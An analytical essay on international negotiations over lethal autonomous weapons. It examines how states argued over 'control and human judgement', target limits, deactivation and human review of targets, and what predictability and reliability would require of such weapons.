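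Neither condition requires a person to approve each strike. A munition without a radio link could be under meaningful human control, while a remote operator who approves fifty targets an hour from a screen he does not understand might have no such control. This is an advantage over accounts that measure control by the number of humans involved. But the conditions would be hard to apply as a legal test, because tracking is a matter of degree. A lawyer reviewing a weapon would need to know how much tracking is enough, and whose reasons count if the designer and the commander want different things.

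### The American formula

The United States sets its own standard in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban any category of weapon or require a person to approve each target. It is internal policy, so the department can change it without other states' agreement. The department ordered a revision in June 2026, so the 2023 wording may no longer be in force.

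The directive requires more than the formula alone suggests. Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development begins and again before the forces receive them. The weapons must also complete their attacks within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions, or else stop or prompt the operator for further instructions.

In 2018, American officials told the expert group why they preferred the term "judgement". They argued that an operator could control every shot and still exercise almost no judgement if he approved the machine's suggestions by reflex. The campaign group Article 36 used much the same example, a man at a fire button, to argue that control has to be meaningful. The American government concluded instead that control was the wrong thing to ask for.

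The two formulas can lead to different conclusions about the same attack. Before launching her munition, the officer studies recent images of the valley, finds no civilian radars there, checks how the munition performed in tests and limits its search to six hours. She decides that the radars are worth the risk and launches the munition, which has no radio link, at nine o'clock. At one o'clock a column of ambulances stops beside an enemy radar, the radar switches on, and the munition dives at it.

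Her decision plausibly satisfies the American formula, since she exercised judgement about where, when and why to use force. It fails any account of meaningful human control that requires timely intervention, because nothing she learned after nine o'clock could affect the strike. If she had set a twenty-minute limit, many supporters of meaningful human control would probably have accepted her decision too. Both sides want a person to think carefully before launch, but they disagree about how long the officer can rely on that judgement.

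According to Varella, the US delegation at the March 2026 talks refused to accept "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Many delegations considered this too weak to protect civilians. Pakistan gave the clearest reason in a later debate on a related American suggestion, when its delegate distinguished care, which is a standard of conduct, from capacity, which is an ability to act. A person can therefore be careful without being able to act, like the driver of a car without brakes.

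The choice between "control" and "judgement" may also matter outside Geneva. Varella quotes the reported wording of an agreement under which OpenAI supplies AI models to the American military. The agreement bars the company's system from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy "requires human control". Since the defence department's main requirement is for human judgement, its lawyers could argue that the restriction rarely applies.

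### From "context-appropriate" to "control and human judgement"

The phrase changed several times between the first rolling texts and the adopted report:

| Version | Wording |
|---|---|
| Rolling text, 26 November 2024 | "Context-appropriate human control and judgement" |
| Rolling text, 18 December 2025 | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" |
| July draft, 7 July 2026 | "Human judgement and control", which need not mean constant direct control |
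| Chair's proposal, 1 September 2026 | "Control and human judgement", with control exercised "directly or indirectly" |
| Adopted report, 4 September 2026 | "Control and human judgement", with control exercised directly or indirectly |

"Meaningful" control implies a minimum, however vague, that the user must meet. "Context-appropriate" control is closer to "appropriate" in the American directive. The necessary amount varies with the weapon and the situation, so a government could argue that very little control is appropriate in a fast engagement.

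The drafters also changed where the requirement appeared. In November 2024, Article 36 praised the second box of the rolling text, on existing law, for linking human control and judgement to compliance with international law. The second box of the December 2025 GGE on LAWS draft no longer mentions control. The requirement is in the third box, among the prohibitions and regulations, and in the fourth, among the things states "should" do. This made it easier to read control as a special measure for LAWS rather than something existing law already requires.

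In den Bosch asked delegations in 2025 what "context-appropriate" meant. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* reproduces his questions. He asked whether compliance with IHL always required human judgement and control while a system was selecting and engaging targets, or whether people could sometimes exercise them more indirectly, for instance before the system selected anything. He also asked which factors should determine the amount and timing of human judgement and control, and issued a background paper on the same subject. Accepting indirect control would allow munitions without a radio link, at least in some circumstances.

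Two groups of states submitted papers that year, both listed by Reaching Critical Will. Eleven European states, including France, Germany, Italy and Norway, sponsored one on the "human element". Another eleven, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Japan and South Korea, proposed draft articles based on IHL. No state sponsored both, although many of the sponsors are military allies. Members of the second group were generally more comfortable with the later changes to the phrase, while the European group was divided. In September 2026, Norway and Bulgaria still preferred the July wording, but Denmark and Finland were ready to accept the Chair's new version.

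The July draft stated explicitly that human judgement and control need not mean constant direct control. This permits a weapon that nobody supervises for part of its flight. Even governments that wanted strong language supported the clarification. Norway called it important because the form and extent of human control vary with the situation and people can contribute to it at different stages of a system's life.

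On 1 September the Chair reversed the order to "control and human judgement", which also changed the position of "human". In "human control and judgement" it describes both nouns, but in the new phrase it describes only judgement. The order of the nouns means little by itself, since control had also come first in November 2024.

The United Kingdom wanted this change. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate said that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that compliance may require. A software boundary that stops a munition from leaving the valley, for example, is a control that works without human intervention. Israel objected that the old phrase treated judgement and control as a single concept, which suggested that people had to control the system continuously. Pakistan replied that people set the boundaries and the time limits, so control is as human as judgement.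 If the text said only "control", someone could read it as allowing a machine to control itself.

The Chair wrote in the next sentence that human beings exercise the control "directly or indirectly", which dealt with much of Pakistan's concern. Greece accepted the new order for that reason. Sri Lanka thought that "indirectly" created a loophole, because it would let people exercise all their control before the mission. Nigeria could accept the word if control remained sufficient for informed human judgement, and Bangladesh wanted to be sure that human involvement did not become merely procedural.

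According to the United Nations transcript, when In den Bosch presented the 3 September draft, he said the provision reflected the previous evening's discussion and that many delegations could accept it, but some still had concerns.

The phrase "directly or indirectly" stayed in the report through the last night of negotiations. At the preparatory meeting the following week, Italy described the report's human element as judgement and control "exercised directly or indirectly", according to the United Nations transcript. Italy used the old word order, which suggests that putting control before judgement made little difference to some delegations. But a government could also cite the adopted order to argue that automated safeguards count as control.

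### Whether control continues after launch

The harder argument on 1 September was about the second half of the Chair's sentence, which allowed human beings to exercise control indirectly "provided they determine", from the anticipated effects of an attack, that it will comply with IHL. An officer who makes this determination once, before the attack, would seem to meet this condition.

Norway objected that a determination before activation is not always enough. Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, attackers must take constant care to spare civilians, which Norway understood to require a new assessment if circumstances change. Pakistan similarly argued that the word "provided" could allow the determination to replace control instead of guiding it. A state could then meet the requirement by deciding in good faith that an attack would be lawful, even if it had no way of restraining the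 weapon afterwards.

Ireland proposed that people should make the necessary judgement, whatever form their control takes, and should remain able to act on it "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore thought that this phrase implied constant human control, which would contradict the idea of autonomy. Its delegate said that in air defence, threats arrive within seconds and a person is unlikely to have time to intervene. Finland noted that every weapon has a point of no return, after which nobody can call off the attack, and suggested deleting the phrase. It added that a LAWS might still be able to abort its own attack.

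Norway answered that the proposal did not require constant control. When the law requires a judgement, people must be able to apply it to the system at that time. On this reading, a sailor does not need to intervene in the last two seconds of a defence gun's firing, because the law does not require a new judgement then. The officer with the six-hour munition may need to reconsider after several hours, and so needs some way to act. This is a good answer, but "throughout the operation" is not a clear way to put it. Finland's deletion and Norway's own addition, that people must be able to act "where reassessment is required by changing circumstances", would together have helped.

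Israel opposed requiring a human determination for each use. It argued that IHL does not require one and that the requirement contradicted the idea of indirect control. It proposed saying only that human beings exercise control directly or indirectly, provided that the use of LAWS complies with IHL. That condition would have added nothing, because the preceding paragraph of the text already required compliance.

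The United Kingdom proposed a compromise in which measures of control give effect to human judgement, and Japan supported it. Pakistan pointed out that the United States had also proposed that people should give effect to their judgements, including through measures taken before use. The positions were therefore closer than they seemed, but for the six-hour munition it still matters whether "giving effect" requires the ability to change the decision later.

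At six o'clock the Chair told the delegations that they were "not in a very comfortable position" on these paragraphs.

### Where governments stand

A government can support "human control" without saying how much control it would accept. Russia told the preparatory meeting that human control over the functioning of these weapons is important for ensuring compliance with IHL, but that states should decide on its forms and methods. If each state decides these for itself, accepting the term places little constraint on Russia.

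China also strongly defended human control. On 1 September its delegate said that control should be the core of the paragraph, because judgement is already part of people's efforts to control a weapon. China joined African states, Pakistan and Mexico in asking for the July wording, although it wanted to keep the statement that control need not be constant. But it considered several of the practical limits that followed too restrictive, and proposed different approaches for different battlefields. A strict rule on human control would have restricted China less under its own narrow description of a LAWS, which would have covered few weapons.

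The United States rejected "human control" but did not want to remove people from the process. It told the group that the rules on attack always require a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the anticipated effects, and measures to limit civilian harm. Other measures, such as redirecting a weapon or cancelling its attack, would depend on what is feasible. After the adoption, the American delegate praised the paragraphs for explaining why control and human judgement are necessary and how they relate, according to the United Nations transcript. The United States seems to oppose a standard of control separate from IHL, which critics could use against a commander who had followed the existing rules.

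Australia similarly holds that control and human judgement are means of complying with IHL, not a distinct legal obligation. Türkiye went further in its statement of 4 September. Its delegate denied that the phrase creates a new legal standard and added that nobody should read it as requiring constant direct control of a weapon "at every phase of its use", according to the United Nations transcript.

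India's position is less clear. Its ambassador told the preparatory meeting that the elements were a strong and carefully balanced foundation that built on the 2019 guiding principles and made them more concrete, but he did not mention control. India wanted more time for deliberation and a forum where states could discuss how they apply the elements at home, which suggests it would prefer to work out their meaning through national practice. During the session, the American delegate credited India with observing that there could be various ways to abort a LAWS.

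Austria, by contrast, said that humans "must always remain in control over autonomous weapons systems". It told the same meeting that the result was well below its expectations, and blamed deletions and last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, that a few delegations had proposed.

The ICRC's position is perhaps the most useful for resolving the dispute. It agreed on 1 September that IHL does not necessarily require direct human control over a weapon. In its view, the law requires people to control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, which means being able to anticipate, direct and limit those effects. This standard allows munitions without a radio link, but a lawyer could still ask how the officer in the six-hour search could limit the effects in the fifth hour.

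In its paper on the July draft, the ICRC asked states to keep both the paragraph and the practical measures attached to it. Human Rights Watch (2026) agreed, and singled out a responsible chain of command in which a human can assess whether an attack complies with the law. Both organisations were right to treat the measures as part of the requirement, because control over effects means little unless someone limits the area, the time or the targets.

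### Whether "control" belongs in humanitarian law

Varella reports that some delegations opposed the term "human control" because it does not appear in IHL. Their objection has some basis in the main rules on attack. Additional Protocol I addresses those who "plan or decide upon" an attack and does not expressly require them to control their weapons. Denmark, which supported the paragraph, conceded that IHL contains no explicit rule on human judgement and control.

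But the law of war used the word "control" long before campaigners took it up in 2013. The 1907 Hague Convention on submarine mines prohibited laying unanchored contact mines unless they became harmless within an hour after the person who laid them ceased to control them. A drifting mine is about the simplest weapon that finds its own target, and the drafters regulated it by reference to a human controller and a time limit. The rule covers only one kind of device and does not establish a general duty.

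The later treaties do not mention human control because their drafters could take for granted that a person would aim the gun or at least choose the target. Denmark argued that the user of an autonomous weapon cannot comply with the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions without some human involvement. The ICRC similarly derives control over effects from existing rules, not from a new standard. If Denmark and the ICRC are right, the paragraph names something the law already requires.

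The main treaties contain no rule on "human control" or "human judgement" in those words, so a government that proposes "human judgement" cannot reject "human control" only because it is new. Israel was more consistent than some other states that raised this objection, because it also objected to a mandatory human determination.

According to Varella, Pakistan argued that states should ask whether safeguards respond to the challenges of this century, whether or not their wording has appeared in IHL before. Pakistan is right, at least about a future instrument. The group's job was to propose elements for one, and states do not need a new instrument to repeat phrases they already have. The objection to new terms still raises a reasonable worry about vagueness, which governments could address by defining what the user has to control, as the ICRC does.

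### What agreement on the phrase settles

According to Reaching Critical Will, Austria warned in September 2025 that a low-quality definition adopted just to reach consensus could damage the discussions "for decades or even centuries". Austria was talking about the description of the weapons, but the worry applies at least as well to definitions of control and human judgement.

The six-hour munition is a reasonable test of the phrase. Türkiye's understanding allows an attack without constant direct control, and Russia would let the munition's owner decide what form of control to use. Sri Lanka argued that real-time control was necessary, so it would presumably object. All three are parties to the convention and none blocked the adopted report, so the officer cannot determine from the phrase alone whether she may launch.

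On 1 September, Ukraine's delegate said that leaving "control" and "judgement" without a full definition could be a deliberate strategy, but that states should adopt it "with our eyes open". He supported criteria that would give the terms some content, and warned that certain actors could exploit the absence of such criteria. After the adoption, Mexico said it would have liked a clearer definition.

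Supporters of the phrase can reply that IHL has always relied on open terms. Proportionality depends on whether civilian harm would be "excessive", and no treaty gives a number. Ukraine cited the standard of the reasonable military commander, which the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia developed to help judge such cases. But proportionality is binding, and commanders, lawyers and courts have spent decades interpreting it. Because the elements are not binding, no court will develop "control and human judgement" in the same way, and more precise content will have to come from negotiators or from what armed forces do.

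The agreement still answers one of the Chair's questions from 2025 by accepting that people may sometimes exercise control indirectly, before a system selects its target. Norway and the ICRC accept this, as do the United States and Israel, so a future proposal to require constant human supervision of every LAWS would go against a fairly broad understanding. A government that wanted to leave the use of force entirely to machines would contradict a text it had accepted, but this demands little of governments, since no delegation seems to have argued for that.

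Norway's proposed sentence would have gone further, by requiring that people remain able to act on a new judgement when circumstances change. It would be a reasonable starting point for negotiators. It would allow the defence gun and a short search over open sea, but the officer with the six-hour munition would need a radio link, a shorter search or a better reason to think that nothing in the valley would change.

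## Target checks and other measures for keeping humans in control

The drafts follow the requirement of control with a list of practical measures. For an officer deciding whether to launch a munition, this list is more useful than the phrase "control and human judgement", because it covers targets, areas, time limits and ways to stop the weapon. Some of the measures come from the limits on operations and the training provisions in the group's 2023 report. The December 2025 GGE on LAWS draft added several more, and negotiators then removed or changed some of these additions.

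| Measure | 2023 report | December 2025 text | July draft | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on types of target, duration, area and scale | When necessary | Yes, including the number of engagements | Yes, including the number of engagements | Probably kept, without the number of engagements |
| Defined perimeter and military objects only | No | Yes | No | Apparently not restored |
| Human assessment or review of targeting | No | A human assesses legal obligations | Part of the measure on the chain of command | Cut, according to press accounts |
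| Limits on changes to mission parameters | No | No significant change without human intervention | Applied while the system was active in an operational context | Kept, with "material" as the probable threshold |
| Deactivation | No | Timely deactivation, self-destruction or similar | Yes | Probably kept |
| Training and understanding | Training and instructions | Training, instructions and measures against automation bias | Measures against bias remained | Weakened: people must be able to understand the system |
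| Human responsibility and chain of command | States and individuals remain responsible | Responsible human chain of command; no transfer of accountability to machines | Yes | Kept, with shorter provisions on enforcement |

### Requirements or examples

The December text introduced the list with "should" and "inter alia", so the measures were recommended examples. On 1 September 2026, delegations argued about whether the new version should make the measures compulsory. According to the United Nations transcript, Ireland insisted that they were not optional and warned that if the list were only illustrative, the text would do little more than restate IHL. Switzerland added that an assessment before the attack is not enough, because someone has to put the technical and operational measures into practice.

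South Korea and Türkiye regarded the measures as examples. South Korea's delegate said which measures were feasible depended on the operation, the people and the weapon. The United States asked the group to decide whether it was listing options or measures that are always necessary, and preferred a longer list of options. If the measures were to be compulsory, it wanted them tied to the rules on attacks. It could not see why a means of deactivation or limits on changing mission parameters would always be necessary.

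The American question was fair, because a torpedo that runs for four minutes towards a warship hardly needs an off-switch, while a munition that searches for two hours probably does. But a government can accept a long list of optional measures without adopting any of them. It would have made sense to require limits on targets, time and area for every LAWS and to make the other measures depend on the weapon.

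### Limits on targets, time, area and scale

Limits on the duration and area of a weapon's search work only in combination. Suppose an officer studies live images of a ten-kilometre square and sees only enemy vehicles on its roads. If the weapon then searches for two hours, a lorry travelling at 50 kilometres an hour could reach the square from 100 kilometres away by the end, so she can infer little from the images about the traffic at that point. If the search lasts ten minutes, she needs to worry only about vehicles within about eight kilometres of the square.

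The December text also recommended limiting the number of engagements a system can undertake autonomously. In den Bosch removed this recommendation on 1 September, arguing that the limit on scale was enough and that delegations did not agree on whether a separate number was needed. Türkiye supported him, saying that some operations combine several platforms and that fixing a number in advance would be impractical. Italy thought the limit would not be an effective control and could lead to a proliferation of systems, presumably because a force with a limit on each weapon could buy more weapons.

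Stop Killer Robots could not see why a state that wanted to uphold the law would not consider the number. Portugal thought the number was relevant to how serious a violation was. Ireland called it one of the few concrete constraints in the text on how long a system could operate on an old human judgement.

A limit on engagements is useful mainly because software can repeat a mistake. If a robotic vehicle with forty rounds misidentifies school buses as troop carriers, it may fire at many of them before anyone notices. A loitering munition that explodes on its first target can make the mistake only once. Italy's objection is partly right, since forty such munitions could do as much harm as the vehicle, but that is a reason to count engagements across the whole operation. The term "scale" could cover such a count, although it does not require a commander to choose a number.

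When In den Bosch called one measure essentially the 2023 language, he was apparently referring to the limits on targets, time, area and scale. Neither Human Rights Watch nor the press reports on the final night list these limits among the deletions, so they probably survived. Every party had already accepted most of them in 2023, so they added less than the new measures.

### Military objectives by nature

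Under IHL, an object can become a lawful target through its nature, location, purpose or use if it contributes effectively to military action and attacking it offers a definite military advantage. A tank is a military objective by nature. A bridge may become one because of its location, a hotel because an army intends to turn it into a headquarters, and a bus because soldiers are travelling in it.

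A bus, unlike a tank, can stop being a target without changing its appearance. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that temporarily carries military personnel and then returns to exclusively civilian use before the strike. The person who put the bus on the target list may have been right at the time, but an autonomous munition that recognises only the bus's shape cannot detect that its use has changed.

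The ICRC therefore wants states to restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. It cites the December text as an earlier version of this restriction, but its wording was looser. States were to keep the weapons within a defined perimeter and "restrict their use to military objects". The rules on attack use the term "military objectives", and a government could argue that a bus full of soldiers is a military object while they are on board.

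By July the text no longer included the perimeter or the restriction to military objects. The ICRC said the removal significantly undermined the elements' effectiveness, and in August it proposed a one-line provision restricting the use of LAWS "to military objectives by nature". At the September session, Stop Killer Robots also regretted the removal. No later statement or account of the text suggests that negotiators accepted the ICRC's provision.

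The restriction would make autonomous weapons considerably less useful militarily. Armies move troops and ammunition in ordinary lorries, and many armed groups have pickup trucks but no tanks. A state fighting such a group could use autonomous weapons against very little of the group's equipment. Lawyers would also have to decide whether a pickup with a machine gun bolted to it is military by nature or only by use.

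The restriction also would not prevent mistakes in recognition. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari points out that classifying mobile rocket launchers as military by nature does not settle whether a sensor has found a launcher or an ice-cream van. The restriction addresses cases where a weapon correctly recognises an object that is no longer a lawful target. Better sensors alone would not solve that problem, so the restriction still seems justified, despite its drawbacks, for weapons that search for hours near civilian traffic.

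### The deleted review of targets

On 26 September 2026, The Washington Post reported, citing documents and three people familiar with the talks, that American and Russian negotiators had removed a provision on human review of targets. According to a summary by the news agency IANS, the provision would have required humans to review military targets identified by AI before an attack. Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons* describes a narrower requirement for a person to check "certain" targets. Neither summary quotes the provision.

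The December text had no separate clause on reviewing targets. The closest wording, in the measure on the chain of command, was "assessment of legal obligations by a human", particularly for the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets. Italy said on 1 September that the measure required the chain of command to evaluate these effects based on a legal assessment, taking into account the operational context.

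Two days later, In den Bosch split one of the measures, according to the United Nations transcript. He gave the beginning its own subparagraph because some delegations had told him it was the crux, and he moved the rest to a new one because many delegations considered it essential. He seems to have been describing the measure on the chain of command. If so, the second part, on human assessment, is probably the provision in the Post's report, and negotiators could then delete it without changing the part on the chain of command.

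A duty to review every target would also have been strange in this text. If a person had to approve each vehicle before the strike, that person would be choosing the specific target, and the weapon would no longer be a LAWS. South Korea and Canada were ready to accept the 3 September draft unchanged, which is unlikely if it amounted to a ban on all such weapons. The deleted provision therefore probably required less than the press summaries suggest.

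Before the session, Sari identified two readings of the clause. It could mean that a human must answer for the legal assessment but need not carry out every part of it, or that only humans may make the assessment. He thought only the first reading was tenable, because of how the duty to verify targets works.

An attacker has to gather information about a possible target, assess how reliable it is, decide whether the target is lawful, and confirm that the object about to be hit is the one assessed. When a weapon selects its own target, people can do only part of this before launch. The Israeli Harpy, for example, circles over an area, compares radar signals with a stored library and dives on a match, but aborts if the radar switches off. Before launch, people decide that active hostile radars are lawful targets, compile the library and set the confidence required for a match. The munition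 then collects the signals, assesses the match and picks out the particular radar. Sari argues that nobody could use such a weapon lawfully if the law reserved every legal determination to humans.

According to Sari, the ICRC takes the opposite view. It treats the attack as beginning when someone activates the weapon, and that person must be satisfied that every possible strike in the area and period will be lawful. The ICRC proposes strict limits to make this assessment realistic. Sari objects that nobody can verify a specific target that the weapon has not yet found.

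The disagreement matters less in simple surroundings. If an officer knows that every radar in a stretch of sea belongs to an enemy warship, she has in effect verified whichever one the munition finds. She has not done so in a valley where a weather station also has a radar, so something has to check the target after launch. Sari describes three ways to do this. The weapon can return control to a person, make the legal assessment itself, or break off whenever an attack would require a judgement beyond its abilities. He thinks returning control slows targeting so much that it defeats the purpose of autonomy. But current systems cannot make judgements about proportionality, and a weapon that breaks off whenever civilians or civilian property are at risk would be much less useful.

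The risk of jamming is a serious practical objection to a compulsory review. An operator can check a target only if the munition can send her a picture and receive her answer. An enemy can jam that link, and has the strongest reason to do so around the air defences and headquarters that an attacker most wants to reach. A munition that had to wait for approval would be useless there once the link was jammed.

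The objection that human review is too slow holds for some weapons. A ship's gun has seconds to stop an incoming missile, and a review might take longer than that. But a munition searching for lorries can usually circle for another minute while someone examines the image.

A duty to review targets when a communications link is available and time allows would answer both objections. The rule on precautions already requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify a target, so this duty would only specify one way to do so. It would need a safeguard to stop governments from avoiding it by buying munitions without links. The third objection, that reviewers may approve whatever the machine proposes, would remain.

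### Whether people catch the machine's mistakes

Automation bias can lead people to miss a problem because the machine did not warn them about it, or to follow a wrong recommendation even though other information contradicts it. The second error is the main danger when an operator reviews a target that the software has already labelled as hostile.

The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested both kinds in a 1999 experiment. Students monitored instruments and responded to events in a simulated flight task. Half had a computer aid that was usually right, and the other half had only the instruments, which were always right. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid gave a wrong recommendation, students followed it in about 65% of cases, although the correct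 readings were available.

The result only partly supports the objection to human review, because participants still rejected about a third of the wrong recommendations. If military reviewers did as well, they would stop about a third of mistaken strikes, though they might also reject some correct targets. They could easily do worse, since an operator under fire may have only the same blurred image to check the machine's label against. Students in a flight simulation are also a poor substitute for trained soldiers.

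Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published a larger experiment closer to military work in 2024. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft in images, and gave some of them advice attributed to an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the algorithm. Those with a little more knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. The participants were members of the public, so the results may not apply to soldiers. But the pattern suggests a short introductory course could make reviewers more trusting without making them better at finding mistakes.

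The same problem arose in air defence during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members, after the system classified the aircraft as an anti-radar missile. According to the British inquiry, the battery's crew had about a minute to decide. That was enough time for a human decision, but they had too little independent information to make a good one.

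A review is therefore more likely to help if the operator sees the image before the machine's label, has another source of information and can reject a target without having to justify the delay. The December text recommended only that states prevent and mitigate automation bias "as much as possible". Armenia welcomed safeguards on bias in the 3 September draft, and Human Rights Watch does not list them among the deletions, so this recommendation is probably still in the text. Without a clause on human review, the recommendation would apply mainly to the people who approve a launch or supervise a weapon.

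### Changing the mission and stopping the weapon

Mission parameters are the settings that define a weapon's task, such as its search area, its time limit and the kinds of object it may attack. Limits on these settings give humans little control if the weapon can change them. For example, an officer may choose a ten-kilometre square to exclude a town just outside it, but software that widens the search after finding nothing could send the weapon into the town.

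Under the December text, a system could not significantly modify its parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission. The July draft applied the measure to systems "active in an operational context". On 1 September, in den Bosch removed that phrase because he thought such changes were undesirable at any time. Italy supported the measure as a limit on systems that keep learning after activation and could alter what a person had entered.

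Türkiye wanted the phrase restored, arguing that weapons must be able to defend themselves, navigate and complete their missions when communications are poor or an enemy is using electronic warfare. As an alternative, it proposed that a person could authorise the use of a system after it had been modified, instead of approving each change in advance. This would suit software that learns between missions, provided that someone examines the result before the next launch. But nobody could give that authorisation in time during a mission without a radio link.

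The measure was still in the text on the afternoon of 4 September, as paragraph 36(d). According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye put on record that the measure does not preclude autonomous functions, including self-protection and navigation, within parameters a human has already authorised. This is mostly reasonable, because a munition that flies around a hill has not changed its mission. But an officer could also authorise in advance a rule that doubles the search area whenever the signal is lost. The weapon would then be following its parameters while searching places she had never assessed. Future negotiators should require the original assessment to cover every area and target that such a rule could add.

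Under the December measure on stopping a weapon, states were to ensure that people could deactivate LAWS in time "and/or" that the weapons had mechanisms to destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves. A munition without a radio link could therefore comply by shutting down after two hours. That would protect civilians from an unexploded weapon that kept searching, but not people on a bus that arrived after one hour, while the weapon was still active.

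The CCW's amended protocol on mines has a much more precise version of this idea. No more than 10% of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand may still function after 120 days. The December text had no comparable figures. On 1 September, Cuba asked for something stronger than that text, an effective human capacity to intervene in, correct or deactivate a system. The accounts of the last night do not mention the deactivation measure, so it probably remained in its flexible form.

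### Training, command and accountability

Under the December text, states should give operators and the chain of command guidance and training so that they understand a system's capabilities and limitations, and should provide human-machine interfaces that people can understand. On 3 September, In den Bosch made what he called a small amendment to the general requirement. States would have to ensure that people can understand the system, rather than that they do, because actual understanding is hard to ensure.

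He had a point, since a government cannot guarantee what a lieutenant has understood, but it can test her before letting her launch a weapon. Under the new wording, a clear manual might be enough even if nobody in the unit has read it. The change seems to have survived. According to the United Nations transcript, the Chair told the November conference's preparatory meeting that the use and anticipated effects of LAWS must be such that they "can be understood".

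A responsible chain of command means that identifiable people authorise the use of a weapon, give instructions and answer to superiors who can discipline them. The December text described it as a chain of "human command and control". In March, Stop Killer Robots said such chains "will and must always be human". But software can already recommend which unit should attack which target. If officers routinely approved these recommendations, the software would make most of the decisions even though everyone in the chain was human.

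The 2019 guiding principles said that accountability cannot be transferred to machines and that states should consider this across a weapon's whole life cycle. The December text repeated both points and added that states must ensure individual accountability in accordance with IHL. If a munition hits a bus, for example, an officer cannot defend herself by saying that the weapon selected the target. But the principle does not determine whether she, her commander or the company that wrote the software is to blame.

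The rule against transferring accountability to machines prevents people from using the weapon as an excuse, but it does not guarantee that someone will be punished for every mistake. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, though some courts also accept recklessness. An officer who reasonably relied on a well-tested munition would probably have committed no crime if it unexpectedly misidentified a bus as an armoured vehicle. Her state could still be responsible for an unlawful strike and owe compensation.

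The December provisions on enforcement were more demanding. They required states to take all appropriate steps to prevent and suppress violations and to have effective internal mechanisms for investigating and reporting incidents. On 3 September, In den Bosch shortened some of the last paragraphs of the elements. He said the shortened paragraphs better reflected states' different obligations. One of them, probably the paragraph on investigations, now contained only the essentials, he said, "without dictating or interfering in internal matters". According to his later summary, the adopted report kept measures on responsibility and accountability, but governments seem to have gained more freedom over how to investigate their own forces.

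### A two-hour search for vehicles

Suppose an officer launches a loitering munition to find vehicles supplying an enemy brigade, and limits it to a ten-kilometre square and two hours. The brigade uses armoured carriers and army lorries, and that morning also moved soldiers in four city buses. The munition is a lethal autonomous weapon because the officer has chosen only the types of vehicle, and it will select the individual vehicle.

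Under the December text, a human in the chain of command should assess the legal effects of the search and consider its ethical implications. The officer should limit the targets, time and area, prevent the munition from changing these limits, and make sure that it shuts down at four o'clock. It can strike only once, because it destroys itself when it does. She should also restrict it to military objects. On the ICRC's reading, she would leave the buses off the target list, but on a looser reading she could include them because they carried soldiers that morning. In either case, nobody has to look at a vehicle just before the munition hits it.

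Under the adopted text, most of her preparations would probably not change. She still has to comply with IHL, and she may not use the munition if its effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the law requires. But no separate measure restricts the munition to military objects, and the clause on human assessment is gone, if the press accounts are right. She could more easily add the buses to the list based on the morning's reports.

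At twenty past three, one of the buses enters the square, carrying civilians on its normal route. If the bus is on the target list, the munition recognises it correctly and dives. Whether the officer broke the law depends largely on whether she should have expected the buses to return to service that afternoon. A clear restriction to military objectives by nature would have protected the passengers whether or not she foresaw this. A review of the target might also have saved them, if the radio link worked and the operator noticed the civilians.

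## What predictability and reliability would require of a weapon

A munition that attacks a bus because buses are on its target list has recognised the bus correctly. Software also mistakes one object for another, and an officer who relies on it needs to know how often and in what surroundings this happens. The adopted elements no longer mention predictability, reliability, traceability or explainability, but an officer still needs this information to apply the rules on attack.

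The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) has tried to clarify what the terms mean for weapons. In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, Holland Michel (2020) summarised the common demand as AI that does what people expect, for reasons they can understand. The harder questions in his study were what level of each property a particular use requires and how to assure it. UNIDIR's *Mystery Machines* (2020), which announced the study, said there was too little clarity about how to measure or enforce such thresholds.

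### Four different properties

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), defines reliability as a system functioning as intended for a given time in a given environment. Predictability is how far people can anticipate what the system will do, and with what effects, in given circumstances. The two often go together, but a weapon can have one without the other.

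An American Patriot battery in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile in February 1991, and the missile killed 28 soldiers in their barracks. Congress's audit office traced the failure to the software's measurement of time, which had a small error that grew the longer the system ran. After about 20 hours the radar would look for a missile in the wrong part of the sky, and this battery had been running for about 100 hours. A crew that knew this could have restarted the system every few hours. The Patriot was unreliable over long periods, but in a way that people could predict and work around. The army had warned its crews about "very long" running times without saying how long that was.

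A munition's software might label 999 of every 1,000 vehicles correctly in tests. The one it mislabels could be a farm trailer with a long pole on it, or an ambulance seen from behind in low sun. If nobody can predict which vehicles it will mislabel, the officer cannot plan around the errors. She may find it easier to use a less accurate weapon lawfully if she knows when it will fail.

Traceability means being able to reconstruct afterwards what a system did and which human decisions led to it. Explainability means being able to tell a person, in terms they can understand, why the system produced an output. Suppose the munition hits the farm trailer, and investigators find a record that software version 4.2 labelled it an armoured carrier at 15:20, within limits that a named captain had approved. They can trace the strike, but they cannot explain the mistake or work out which other trailers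 are at risk, because the record does not show what about the trailer led to that label.

A radar-hunting munition tends to have the opposite problem. An engineer can explain why it would attack a given radar, because the radar's signal matches an entry in the munition's library. But the munition destroys its records when it explodes, so if it had no radio link, investigators may never learn which signal it followed. A serious traceability requirement would therefore affect hardware too, since the munition would have to transmit its records before impact or carry a recorder that survives the explosion.

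### The machine and the place

Engineers usually call a system predictable if it responds to the same inputs in the same way, or if it performs in use as it did in tests. Under IHL, the predictability of a weapon's effects matters more. The radar-hunting munition is as predictable in the technical sense beside an airport as over open sea, but its effects are predictable only at sea.

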